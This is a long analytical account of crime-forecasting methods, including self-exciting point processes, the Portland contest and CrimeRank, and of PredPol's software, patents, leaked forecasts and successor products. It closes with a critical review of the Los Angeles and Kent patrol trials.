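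The Knox test, which counts pairs of events close in both space and time, could not show whether one shooting led to another. It found significant clustering within 134 metres and 11 minutes, but also within two kilometres and 14 days. Shootings concentrated on weekend nights in a few neighbourhoods would show significant clustering even if none led to another. Loeffler and Flaxman therefore fitted a self-exciting model to 9,410 shootings from 2010 to 2012. Its background rate was a map smoothed over 1.6 kilometres, multiplied by a citywide trend smoothed over 14 days.

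In the model, triggering accounted for 13 per cent of shootings, with an average delay of 10 minutes and a typical distance of 126 metres. Loeffler and Flaxman concluded that this fits a single gunfight better than a feud that spreads over days or weeks. Permanent differences between streets cannot explain a burst that ends within half an hour, so mistaking those differences for triggering is a less serious problem here than in Pittsburgh. The result also held up fairly well when they changed the background. With narrower bandwidths, the average delay was 12 to 20 minutes.

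They excluded the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, which accounted for 36 per cent of all the gunfire. When those days were included, θ, the estimated contagion, more than tripled, from 0.13 to 0.43. The holidays lead people to fire into the air at midnight, so their shots cluster in time even if none of them is responding to the others.

*Scalable Bayesian inference for self-excitatory stochastic processes* (Holbrook, Loeffler and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to more than 55,000 shootings between 2006 and 2019, recorded to the exact second and again excluding the holidays. The share of triggered shootings hardly changed, but the delay and distance depended heavily on whether two sounds of gunfire close together counted as one event.

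| Data | Share triggered | Average delay | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, merging events within 1 minute and 100 m | 13% | 10 minutes | 126 m |
| 2006–2019, no merging | 15% | 1 minute | 70 m |
| 2006–2019, merging events within 1 minute and 100 m | – | 46 minutes | 262 m |

Merging removed only 8 per cent of the events from the longer record but made the average delay 46 times as long. Holbrook and colleagues doubt that all the triggered gunfire is retaliation, since one person may fire several times. Real retaliation may come days or months later, and they suggest a model with several kernels to separate it from repeated firing by one person.

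Both studies could have missed slower contagion. An exponential kernel has one average delay, so the fitted delay mostly reflects the strongest pattern, which is the burst within minutes. The longer study also estimated the background by smoothing each shooting over the surrounding 1.6 kilometres and the weeks before and after it, so a local feud that lasted a fortnight would mostly count as background. The studies give good evidence for brief bursts but weaker evidence against retaliation over several weeks.

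Triggering improved Loeffler and Flaxman's predictions of shootings. The correlation between the expected and actual number of shootings per square kilometre and hour rose from 0.06 with the background alone to 0.20 with triggering. But they had smoothed the background so heavily that it was a weak baseline, and most of the extra risk had passed before a patrol could arrive. They considered patrols in lasting hotspots more promising than reacting to each shooting.

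A more flexible background rate reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of location for crimes triggering one another. In *Cox-Hawkes*, Miscouridou, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) estimate triggering together with a background that multiplies a smooth random surface over the map by a smooth random curve over time. As in the 2011 burglary model, though, the time trend is the same everywhere. Miscouridou and colleagues also point out that a model without triggering may predict accurately and still lead researchers to the wrong explanation.

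### The 2017 Portland challenge

The 2011 contest used the same year of data to tune its settings and to score the results. The US National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Department of Justice, prevented this in its own contest by asking for forecasts of crimes that had not yet happened. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) describe that contest and their winning entry in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*.

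Entrants received 958,499 records of calls for police service in Portland, Oregon, covering five years. They had until 28 February 2017 to submit forecasts for periods of one, two, four, eight and twelve weeks starting on 1 March. The forecasts covered four categories: burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls. Entrants chose their own cells, from about 76 to 183 metres across if square, and flagged between 0.17 and 0.51 per cent of the city. The minimum area mattered because Reinhart and Greenhouse had sometimes obtained the best PAI in their simulations by flagging one 100-metre cell that happened to contain several crimes.

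The institute awarded 40 prizes, one for each combination of category, period and score. The scores were PAI and the prediction efficiency index (PEI):

$$\text{PEI}=\frac{n}{n^*}$$

Here *n* is the number of crimes in the flagged cells, and *n*\* is the largest number that any set of cells with the same total area on the same grid could have contained. A PEI of 1 means that no other such set would have contained more crimes.

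Flaxman and colleagues combined kernel density maps with a smooth surface over space and time that could pick up patterns the maps missed. Each map used a different window of past time and had its own weight. The team tried a very large number of combinations of cell size, bandwidth, window length and other settings, and kept those with the best average PEI on the matching weeks of earlier years. It won nine prizes and tied for first place among large organisations.

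After the contest, they compared the full model with simpler versions on the 20 forecasts to measure what each part contributed.

| Simpler version | Forecasts where the full model was better | Average gain in PEI |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel density map with standard settings | 18 of 20 | 0.16 |
| No smooth surface | 15 of 20 | 0.05 |
| No rotation of the grid | 10 of 20 | 0.029 |
| Fixed cells of 600 by 600 feet | 6 of 20 | 0.019 |

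Most of the gain came from using several time windows and tuning the settings, while the more sophisticated surface added much less. Tuning mattered especially for rare crimes. In one-week forecasts, 44 per cent of the combinations of settings tried for burglary and 41 per cent of those for car theft caught no crimes in the earlier years. The standard density map often caught no burglaries or car thefts in the contest period.

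Flaxman and colleagues used that density map as the simple baseline in their contest paper, and did not run a plain count of past crimes per cell or a self-exciting model. They say that their method beat self-exciting models for rare crimes, but they were comparing it with published results. Their forecasts typically caught 10 per cent of a week's burglaries on 0.5 per cent of Portland, compared with 5 per cent of a day's burglaries on a similar share of the San Fernando Valley in 2011. This comparison cannot show which method is better, because the cities, cell sizes and forecast periods all differed, and Portland's burglary category included calls about prowlers.

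The two methods are also closely related. Flaxman and colleagues show that if a triggering kernel stays constant for *D* days after a crime and then drops to zero, the triggering term is exactly a kernel density map of the last *D* days. Several such maps with separate weights can therefore approximate any pattern of decay in steps. Their model multiplies the effects of past crimes together, whereas a standard self-exciting model adds them. Forecasters still have to choose how much weight to give crimes of each age. For one-week burglary forecasts, Flaxman and colleagues' best settings used six windows of 10 days, or two months in all. For all calls, they used nine windows of 69 days, or nearly two years. They found no settings that were consistently best across the contest, so these windows may partly reflect chance.

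Scores in the contest also depended heavily on the type of crime. For all calls, the best entrant reached a PEI of nearly 0.9 over one week, and the best scores rose to 0.97 over longer periods. With that many calls, the busiest places are easy to identify. For burglary, a longer forecast period barely improved the best score. Flaxman and colleagues suggest that burglary may be predictable only up to a point, though a shortage of data would have a similar effect.

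Flaxman and colleagues were also concerned that a good result might not last, and cited Rosser and Cheng's 2016 work on how fragile forecasting models can be. To address this in the self-exciting model, Rosser and Cheng used a kernel that spreads risk equally in all directions, whereas the 2011 kernel spread it further along the street grid. Flaxman and colleagues tested their own model with 13 successive one-week forecasts. The scores varied from week to week, but there was little sign that the settings had worked only for the first week.

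### Training a model to rank

Maximum likelihood fits a model to the rate in every cell, but police use only the few cells ranked highest. In *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots* (2020), Mohler, Porter and colleagues instead trained a model, CrimeRank, to maximise PAI directly. Their team had the best PAI results in the Portland contest.

PAI is hard to maximise because it changes in jumps. Raising a cell's score has no effect on PAI until the cell overtakes another and enters the flagged group, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. CrimeRank instead compares pairs of cells. It calculates how much PAI would change if the two swapped places, then raises the score of the cell with more crime and lowers the other's by an amount that depends on that change. If both cells are flagged, or neither is, swapping them doesn't change PAI, so the pair doesn't affect the scores. CrimeRank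 builds its scores from decision trees, which use the number of crimes in the cell in each of the past 52 weeks.

CrimeRank can also move the flagged squares off the fixed grid. In an example with 16 cells and four crimes, each in a different cell, two flagged cells can catch at most two crimes, for a PAI of 4. If the crimes lie near the edges of their cells, two squares of the same size placed off the grid can catch all four, for a PAI of 8. The gain comes entirely from moving the squares, as the predicted risk is unchanged.

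For street crime in Portland, *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots* reports these scores:

| Method | PAI |
|---|---|
| CrimeRank with rotated squares | 100.6 |
| CrimeRank | 91.6 |
| Regression on weekly crime counts | 84.2 |
| Self-exciting model | 84.0 |
| Neural network | 75.0 |
| Random forest | 68.7 |
| Kernel density map | 58.3 |

The self-exciting model scored 44 per cent higher than the kernel density map, but no higher than an ordinary regression on the weekly counts. The regression has no triggering kernel and gives each of the past 52 weeks a weight, so it is the closest method in the table to a simple count map. The baselines did not include an unweighted count, which would have shown whether the density map scored lower because it did not account for recent changes or because it smoothed crime across neighbouring cells.

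Street crime is also a poor test of triggering because its hotspots are so stable. A recent burglary should carry more information about future crime than a recent street crime does, so although the regression and the self-exciting model performed equally well on street crime, they may not on burglary.

Later researchers have trained neural networks to rank locations by risk. *SpatialRank* (2023) trains a model to predict the riskiest locations in the next period from features such as rainfall, traffic volume and road length. It balances the quality of the ranking across the whole city against its quality within local areas. Using such features is one way to handle the place problem, because a model given traffic and weather data does not have to treat their effects as contagion.

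### Street networks and neural networks

*Spatio-Temporal-Network Point Processes for Modeling Crime Events with Landmarks* (Dong, Mateu and Xie, 2024) fits a self-exciting model that measures distance along the streets, as Rosser and colleagues did for their hotspot map. The data are 47,125 thefts and robberies in Valencia, Spain, from 2015 to 2019. Each crime is labelled with one of three crime types and the most common kind of landmark nearby, such as a restaurant, bank or nightclub, which gives 21 combinations. A neural network estimates which kinds of crime tend to trigger which others.

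Dong and colleagues report significant improvements over existing methods. The landmark labels make the model more informative, but the effects of place and contagion remain confounded. Thefts near nightclubs will follow one another every weekend, even if no thief is copying another. Unless the background rate accounts for that weekly cycle, the model can wrongly attribute later thefts to triggering by earlier ones.

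*Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) adapts neural networks from computer vision, which treat the city as an image made of grid cells, and adds data on people's movements. Its precision was low even with small cells, and according to the paper, even smaller cells would produce more false alarms. The locations in its crime data were blurred for privacy, which limits how small the cells can usefully be.

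A neural network can also replace the triggering kernel. Chukwuemeka, You and Jun (2026), in *Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Neural Hawkes Processes*, do this with a model in which past events may raise or lower the risk of later ones. In simulations, it recovered sensible intensity patterns in space and time, while an existing neural model that used only event times did not. The paper also found that a good likelihood score does not guarantee a sensible intensity. The comparison shows the value of adding locations, but it does not test whether the neural network beats a simple hotspot map. The real data were terrorist attacks in Pakistan.

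### What replayed data cannot show

All of these tests score forecasts against crimes that happened while police were already patrolling. Suppose two streets would each have ten burglaries a year without patrols, but regular patrols on one of them prevent half. The records would then show ten burglaries on the unpatrolled street and five on the patrolled one. A forecast that flags the unpatrolled street would score twice as well as one that flags the patrolled street, although the underlying risk is the same. If police followed the better-scoring forecast and moved the patrol, burglaries on the street they left would double. Testers can't detect this problem from crime reports alone, because they would also need to know where officers had been and what effect they had.

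A patrol would not necessarily have prevented a burglary that fell inside a flagged cell. In the 2011 comparison, 660 burglaries fell in flagged cells, but an officer might have passed through at the wrong hour, or the burglar might have gone to the next street instead. Tests on past data cannot measure what extra patrols would have changed. To measure that, police have to send officers to some cells and not others, ideally at random, and compare what happens.

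## How PredPol turned the model into patrol boxes

Mohler and colleagues described in 2015 how their software gave Los Angeles Police Department officers forecasts before their shifts began, in a form they could use in a car. Two of the researchers, the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, had also co-founded PredPol, which sold the model's forecasts to police forces.

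### From a burglary report to a box

Suppose a burglary in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles is entered in the police department's records system at 9.20 p.m. on a Monday. Once an hour, a program on the department's server encrypts the address, date, time and type of each new crime and sends them to cloud servers. Software there uses a Google service to convert the address into coordinates and stores the point.

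At 4 a.m. on Tuesday, the software runs EM on the last 365 days of crime to re-estimate θ, ω and the background rate of every box. It then ranks the division's boxes by intensity and picks the top 20 for each of two 12-hour shifts, a day shift that starts at 6 a.m. and a night shift that starts at 6 p.m. Before each shift, a patrol commander logs in to a website and prints a map of the boxes with a list of the nearest cross streets. Officers get the printout at roll call.

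If the burglary has lifted its box into the top 20, officers treat that box like the other 19. Between calls, they are supposed to "get in the box". Commanders in Los Angeles prescribed no tactics, so one team might look for minor offences while another chatted with residents. Officers logged the time on their car's computer when they entered a box and again when they left. The minutes in between are the dosage. A crew that rushed off to an emergency without logging out would have inflated the dosage, and Mohler and colleagues thought that GPS in the cars would be more precise.

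Although crime reports arrived every hour, the model ran only once a day. A burglary entered at 2 a.m. could affect the boxes for the 6 a.m. shift, but one entered at 5 a.m. could not affect the boxes until the next day's 6 a.m. shift, 25 hours later. By then, about 10 per cent of the remaining extra risk from that burglary has passed if the average delay between a crime and one it triggers is ten days, or about 40 per cent if the delay is two days. The night shift always started with a forecast that was 14 hours old.

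The published formula has no term for the time of day, and the triggered risk barely changes in 12 hours, so the day and night shifts should get almost the same boxes. Mohler and colleagues write that the software scored each box separately for each shift, but they don't explain how.

### The box, the year and the number 20

Mohler and colleagues chose 150-metre boxes because that was about the size of a city block in Foothill, the first Los Angeles division in their trials. They used the same size everywhere, including in two Kent districts, each about three times as large as Foothill. They could have chosen the size by maximum likelihood instead, and the best size generally shrinks as data accumulate. But for the same total area, officers find many small boxes harder to patrol than a few large ones.

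Smaller boxes make crime estimates noisier, while larger boxes are harder for one officer to cover. A box that averages four background crimes a year will typically record between two and six by chance. With sides half as long, a box would average one crime a year and typically record none, one or two, so the ranking would depend heavily on luck. With sides twice as long, it would average 16 and its estimated rate would be steadier, but opposite corners would be more than 400 metres apart, and an officer parked in one would not deter crime in the other.

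The researchers also describe the choice of 365 days as subjective, though other studies of hotspot policing had used one to two years of data. A year covers every season once and provides more crimes for the background estimate than a few months would, but it makes the forecast slow to react when a place changes. Suppose a box had 12 burglaries in the first half of the year and none after police arrested the burglar. Unless the model attributes many of the 12 to triggering, the box will still rank above one with ten burglaries spread evenly over the year. Its rank will fall only as the old burglaries drop out of the record.

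Mohler and colleagues give no reason for choosing 20 boxes per shift. The boxes covered 0.45 square kilometres in total, which was 1.32 per cent of the Southwest Division but 0.11 per cent of Maidstone, a district in Kent. More boxes would cover more crime but spread officers more thinly. PredPol suggested that officers might spend as much as 15 minutes in each box every two hours. For 20 boxes over a 12-hour shift, that would take up to 30 hours of officer time, whereas officers in the Los Angeles trials logged about ten hours a day per division.

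The software could move its boxes every day, but it mostly left them in place. In the Southwest Division, it flagged an average of 97 per cent of its 20 boxes again for the same shift the next day, 75 per cent after 15 days and 62 per cent after 30. The police crime analyst who drew boxes for comparison repeated 27 per cent of them the next day and 3 per cent after a month.

These boxes moved little more than the hotspots on an ordinary map would, although PredPol contrasted its forecasts with "rear view mirror" maps of past crime. This may be because the background rate largely determined the top 20, or because the extra risk after a crime faded slowly. The fitted values of θ and ω would help to settle this, but Mohler and colleagues did not publish them.

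### What the patent adds

PredPol described a fuller version of the system in its patents. The first application, a provisional one dated 8 September 2011, has the ETAS model in its title. A later patent in the same family, *Event forecasting system*, acknowledges grants from the US National Science Foundation and from Army and Air Force research programmes, which may give the government certain rights in the invention.

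In this version, the software runs ETAS separately for each type of crime. For every cell, it stores the probability of that crime in each hour of the day and over the whole day. A commander then selects the crime types, the shift and the number of boxes, and the software combines the stored probabilities to score and rank the cells. The map marks the boxes in red, with symbols for the likely crime and the riskiest time. Hourly probabilities would explain how the day and night shifts could get different boxes, although the main text of the patent does not say how the software calculates those probabilities.

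The patent also has two rules that the 2015 paper lacks. Under one, if two crimes happen in the same cell within an hour of each other, the software does not count the first as a possible trigger of the second. Patrol plans change only once a day, so they cannot respond to a burst that ends within an hour, and including it would make the estimated risk fade too quickly. PredPol reported that leaving such pairs out made daily forecasts more accurate on past data. How much triggering the rule removes depends on the crime. For the gunfire in Washington, where triggered shots followed after ten minutes on average, the rule would remove nearly all the triggering.

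Repeat crimes at exactly the same address can distort the fit, so the other rule stops the software from counting them as triggers of crimes at other addresses.

The main claims, which define what the patent protects, cover the forecast report and its map, which shows outlined high-risk areas, street names, a time window, and the type and probability of the expected crime. ETAS does not appear in these claims. PredPol also listed uses outside policing, such as forecasting traffic accidents and roadside bombs.

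### What PredPol did not publish

The 2015 formula is simpler than the 2011 burglary model, but the company had also considered a more elaborate version, which the patent describes. PredPol never released its commercial code, so the published formula and the patent don't establish which version ran in a given city and year. When Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the method on Oakland drug records in 2016, they had to use the published algorithm instead of the company's own forecasts.

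Outsiders therefore do not know several details that affect the ranking: the fitted parameters for any customer, how the scoring step weighed a likely car theft against a less likely robbery, and whether triggered risk ever crossed from one box to the next. They also cannot check whether the method changed while PredPol was selling it.

The company was more open about its inputs. It said it used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no data on race. *What is the system trying to predict?*, a summary by the US research group Upturn, lists the same three inputs. The Los Angeles trials forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but Upturn's list of the crime types PredPol could forecast includes assault and drug crime.

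The model's data included incidents discovered by police as well as those reported by residents, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes. Past patrol decisions could therefore affect the forecast even though race was not an input. The size of the effect depended on which crime types each police force selected, because victims report most burglaries, while officers find most drug offences themselves.

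### The leaked forecasts

The best evidence of what customers received comes from files that PredPol kept in cloud storage without a password. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to the storage. Reporters at Gizmodo, a technology news site, found the files and analysed them with The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. They downloaded the files in June 2020 and January 2021, and obtained 7.8 million forecasts for 70 jurisdictions. Each file was a one-page map for one shift, with addresses that marked the centres of the boxes.

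Some of the files covered uses other than city policing, such as one customer's forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela's Boscán oil field and another's forecasts of protests in Bahrain. The Markup limited its analysis to 38 US city and county forces that had at least six months of forecasts and whose use of the software it could confirm. That left 5.9 million forecasts.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* showed that the number of boxes varied widely. Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, received about 80 forecasts a day, and the median for the other 37 places was 107.

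| Place | Forecasts per day | Per 1,000 residents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Just over 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Plainfield, New Jersey | About 80 | 1.5 |
| Niles, Illinois | 231 | 8 |

Niles has about half as many residents as Plainfield but received nearly three times as many forecasts. The difference probably reflects the settings more than the crime rate, since customers could choose the crime types, shifts and number of boxes. The Los Angeles figure fits this explanation. The trial setting of 20 boxes per division for each of two shifts would have given the city's 21 divisions 840 boxes a day, not far below the actual number.

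In Plainfield, 80 forecasts a day over four shifts also comes to 20 per shift. But each shift lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, so the shifts overlapped, and on average nearly 40 forecasts were active at any moment. During the ten months The Markup studied, Plainfield police never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in a day, so even with perfect forecasts, most of the boxes would have had no crime.

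### The company from 2011 to 2023

PredPol grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to Upturn, academics at UCLA and Santa Clara University spent six years developing the tool with police in the Californian cities of Los Angeles and Santa Cruz. The Markup dates its release to 2011. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Policing* described the early work in Santa Cruz, where police used forecasts of burglaries and other crimes to decide where to send officers. The first randomised trial began in Foothill in November 2011.

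Five of the seven researchers who tested the system in the 2015 paper had a stake in PredPol. Two were co-founders and three sat on its board of advisers, as the paper disclosed. *Crimes and earthquakes* (Freiberger, August 2015) reported that the software was spreading to more parts of Los Angeles.

Small forces could afford PredPol. Plainfield's contract set a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a one-year extension. At 80 forecasts a day, the first year cost about 70 cents per forecast. When officers did patrol the boxes, their time cost more than the forecasts.

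PredPol's total number of customers cannot be derived from The Markup's sample of 38 police forces, because the sample leaves out customers whose use The Markup could not confirm. The sample covers forecasts from 2018 onwards, and by The Markup's dates only 18 of the forces were still receiving them in late January 2021. Nine had stopped by the end of 2019 and another 11 stopped during 2020, while Birmingham, Alabama, started in September 2019 and Fort Myers, Florida, that December. The digital rights group EFF wrote that around 38 cities used the software in 2021, the same number as in the whole sample.

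Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore ended the department's PredPol programme in April 2020 and cited the pandemic's effect on the budget. In June, Santa Cruz, where police had helped to develop the software, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Techdirt's critical article *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) attributed the change to the old name's poor reputation, but the company was also selling a different mix of services by then. In 2022 it offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. The cheaper levels showed where officers had been and let the police choose their own patrol areas, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

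Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. That August, the chief executive of SoundThinking, until recently named ShotSpotter after its gunshot detection system, told investors that the company was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica. According to The Markup, SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but not its senior managers, and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter.

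It is less clear what else SoundThinking acquired. WIRED, as quoted by Techdirt, reported that the deal included patents. SoundThinking's senior vice president Sam Klepper told The Markup that the company would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had bought none of its crime prediction technology or source code. Even if that is accurate, SoundThinking could build PredPol's forecasting system without the original code if it owns the forecasting patents.

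### ResourceRouter, the successor

ResourceRouter is more plausibly linked to HunchLab, a PredPol competitor that SoundThinking bought in 2018, than to PredPol. *What is ResourceRouter?*, in the local newsletter Worcester Sucks, calls it a repackaging of both. But the city council of Worcester, Massachusetts, approved the product in 2021, under the name ShotSpotter Connect, two years before the Geolitica deal.

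In late 2026, SoundThinking's *Simplify the Complexity of Patrol Operations* describes software that generates patrol assignments for each shift and beat from crime records and features of the surroundings. SoundThinking's Q&A page, *ResourceRouter*, adds that gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, car theft and other theft each have their own model. Other inputs include weather, holidays, time of day and the locations of businesses that sell alcohol.

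ResourceRouter therefore differs from PredPol mainly in its inputs and its controls on patrol time. *A Citizen's Guide to ResourceRouter* (SoundThinking, 2021, updated 2023) explains that the company tests each new model against the last six months of actual crime before a force starts using it. An officer who enters a box sees recent crimes there and suggested activities that do not involve enforcement, and a timer alerts the officer after 15 minutes. PredPol's trial did not limit the time officers spent in a box.

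The guide mentions repeat and near-repeat crime among the patterns behind the model but gives no formula, so outsiders cannot tell whether a recent burglary raises a box's score much as it would in ETAS, or how much weight it has relative to the weather. The company's statements about its data are also inconsistent. The guide says ResourceRouter uses no demographic data, then lists census data on "social, economic, housing, and demographic characteristics" among its sources, with population density and vehicle density as examples. It also says the software excludes vandalism, but SoundThinking's *Crime Modeling Policy* (2021) allows vandalism and simple assault as exceptions.

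SoundThinking presents ResourceRouter as an alternative to predictive policing, which the guide defines as using historical crime data to predict where crimes may occur. By that definition, ResourceRouter is predictive policing with extra inputs. *Rocky Mount Police Department*, an entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, also classifies it as predictive policing.

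Worcester's police described their use of the software in 2024. It assigned one box to each of the city's 20 patrol routes every eight hours, and officers were to visit the box on foot three times per shift, for 15 minutes each time. Over six months, they reported visiting 11,172 locations for a total of 804,021 minutes. The software would have assigned about 11,000 boxes in that time, so the department was probably counting each box once per shift. On that count, officers averaged 72 minutes per box, compared with the planned 45, although the timer is meant to keep them from staying too long. The city paid $48,750 a year for the software.

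ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024, according to *SoundThinking more than doubles ResourceRouter adoption in 2024*, TipRanks' summary of a company announcement. The company credited the growth to new features that had little to do with forecasting and put building gate codes, warrants and lookout notices on officers' phones. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ResourceRouter as one of six tools on its platform. The chief executive's letter to shareholders in that report describes four product lines, for gunshots, number plates, concealed weapons and criminal records, and does not mention patrol forecasts.

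## The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mohler and colleagues compared the ETAS software with police crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two districts of Kent, in south-east England. They tested which predicted crime more accurately and whether crime fell when officers patrolled the predicted areas. ETAS was clearly more accurate, although it used a year of crime data and none of the forecasts it was compared with did. The evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker than the commonly quoted 7.4 per cent fall suggests.

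### Two maps for every shift

The software and an analyst each chose the same number of boxes for each shift, normally 20 per division. In the Kent districts, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, patrols never saw the boxes. The researchers counted how many recorded crimes fell inside each set over 58 days. Both sets were scored on the same crimes on the same days, which makes Kent the cleanest test of accuracy.

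In Los Angeles, a random number generator picked which of the two maps officers would patrol for the next 24 hours. It did so only after both maps were ready, so an analyst could not put more effort into the maps that would be used. The maps looked identical except for the positions of the boxes, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew about the difference.

| Division | Dates | ETAS days | Analyst days |
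|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | November 2011 – April 2012 | 62 | 62 |
| North Hollywood | March – September 2012 | 70 | 82 |
| Southwest | May 2012 – January 2013 | 117 | 117 |

That makes 510 days, counting each division's days separately and leaving out those when the analyst was away.

Southwest also served as a silent test, though a less tidy one because the two methods were scored on different days and different crimes. The researchers scored the ETAS boxes on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map, and the analyst's boxes on the 117 days when officers had the ETAS map, so neither set of boxes received directed patrols on the days it was scored.

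Many earlier trials of hotspot patrols fixed a list of hotspots at the start and randomly gave some of them extra officers. That would not work here, because the boxes could change every shift. The researchers randomised days instead, so the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions. They could also count crime across the whole division, including burglaries that patrols had only pushed around the corner. The drawback is that Monday's patrols may affect crime on Tuesday, which may be assigned to the other condition.

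### How accurate the boxes were

In Kent, one analyst spent three to four hours a day placing 80 boxes, mainly around the homes, workplaces and associates of known prolific offenders. Burglaries near those places influenced the map far more than burglaries with no known link to an offender. The Los Angeles analysts spent an hour and a half to two hours a day and mostly put boxes on small clusters of recent crimes. This works out at two or three minutes per box for an analyst with two shifts to fill.

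| District | Share of area flagged | Caught by ETAS | Caught by analyst | PAI, ETAS / analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 0.11% | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 85.2 / 59.6 |
| Sevenoaks | 0.12% | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 55.7 / 32.8 |
| Southwest | 1.32% | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 3.5 / 1.6 |

ETAS predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times the share of crime that the analysts did. Mohler and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a gap in ETAS's favour. With a two-sided test, the Maidstone result alone would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. But in the two Kent districts combined, ETAS predicted 99 crimes and the analysts 65, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. For Southwest the paper gives two p-values, 0.0012 and 0.0184, and the counts support the first.

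ETAS also did better than the analysts on days when officers patrolled the boxes. Across the three Los Angeles divisions, 4.2 per cent of crimes fell in the ETAS boxes on ETAS days, compared with 2.2 per cent in the analysts' boxes on analyst days.

Despite the higher hit rate, only about one ETAS box in 100 had a target crime during its shift in Southwest, and about one in 40 in Maidstone.

The PAI was 24 times higher in Maidstone than in Southwest mostly because Maidstone is larger, not because the software was 24 times better there. The hit rate in Maidstone was about twice as high, and the 20 boxes covered a share of its 393 square kilometres nearly 12 times smaller than their share of Southwest's 34. Multiplying these two factors gives 24.

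If all of Maidstone's crime had happened within a built-up core the size of Southwest, and the police had drawn their boundary around that core, the same boxes would have caught the same 60 crimes, but the PAI would have been 7.4 instead of 85.2. Including the 359 square kilometres outside the core raises the PAI without making the forecast harder. The crimes also differed, since only the Kent test included criminal damage. Mohler and colleagues accept that PAI is a poor way to compare regions, and argue that the gap between two methods in the same place is a better guide.

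### The map that ETAS did not face

The analysts' predictions are a reasonable stand-in for what the police would otherwise have done, but comparing the model with them is a poor way to measure what the model adds. Across the Los Angeles and Kent trials, each analyst placed between 8 and 19 per cent of their boxes in places with no recorded crime during the entire trial. The researchers suggest that people struggle to keep track of so many locations at once.

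They therefore also scored two simple maps, which rank boxes by the number of crimes in the last three or seven days.

| District | ETAS | Analyst | 7-day count | 3-day count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Southwest | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

None of the analysts did significantly better than the seven-day count. ETAS performed better than both counts by a clear margin.

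But these maps use very little data. Southwest recorded about eight target crimes a day, so a three-day map ranks roughly 1,500 boxes from 25 crimes. Nearly every box on its list is there because of a single incident. A seven-day map uses about 59 crimes. ETAS used 365 days of data, or about 3,000 crimes, which is enough to show which boxes have crimes month after month.

The trials did not include a count of crimes over the same 365 days as a comparison. Such a count is nearly the gridded model with θ set to zero, so including it would have shown what the triggering term contributed. In the table, the seven-day map does better than the three-day map in all three places, which is weak evidence that using a longer crime history helps by itself. In Portland, an ordinary regression on a year of weekly counts later matched a self-exciting model for street crime.

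Mohler and colleagues address this point by citing Mohler's study of homicide in Chicago, in which the model outperformed a map of chronic hotspots that is a special case of the model. They also cite their 2011 burglary study as evidence that ETAS does better than kernel density estimation, but that study compared ETAS with a prospective hotspot map, which has no background rate. Neither study covers the mixture of burglary and vehicle crime in Los Angeles.

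### Boxes that stayed where they were

The researchers presented the trials as a test of whether police can disrupt hotspots that change from day to day, but 97 per cent of the ETAS boxes in Southwest recurred the next day and 62 per cent recurred after 30 days. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent.

With 20 boxes on the list, 97 per cent means a new box appeared about three times in five days. Police recorded about 42 target crimes in the division over the same five days, so at most one crime in 14 can have pushed a new box onto the list. Some of the changes must have come from old crimes dropping out of the 365-day record.

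The later figures suggest that a core of boxes stayed on the list while others moved on and off it. If 3 per cent of the boxes had left for good each day, 40 per cent of the original list would have remained after a month, not 62 per cent. So some boxes must have dropped off and come back, as happens when several boxes around twentieth place have nearly equal scores.

This means the boxes did not move around the division to follow each burglary with a patrol on the same street the next day. Either the background rates determined nearly all of the box placements, or the triggered risk faded so slowly that it acted much like a count map that gives extra weight to recent months. The researchers could have measured the influence of triggering by rerunning the model with θ set to zero and counting how many boxes changed.

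Lasting hotspots are good places to send officers, and most of the criminologists' evidence for hotspot policing comes from them. But with a stable list, the trial compared something close to a good long-run hotspot map with analysts who reacted to the past week, so it provides little evidence about short-lived risk. Later work in Pittsburgh separated lasting hotspots from temporary ones. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) built models specifically to predict temporary hotspots and ran a 12-month crossover experiment with weekly patrol assignments.

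### Time in the boxes

Officers logged an average of 617 minutes a day per division in ETAS boxes and 552 in the analysts' boxes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A typical stop lasted 20 minutes. Some patrol units in Southwest spent nearly 10,000 minutes in boxes over the trial and others less than 1,000, but each unit divided its time almost evenly between the two kinds of map.

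This even split supports the claim that officers did not favour either side, but it does not prove that they could not tell the maps apart. An officer in Southwest who worked several days a week would have seen the same 20 boxes recur on some days and an almost completely new set on others. Mohler and colleagues do not report asking officers whether they had noticed.

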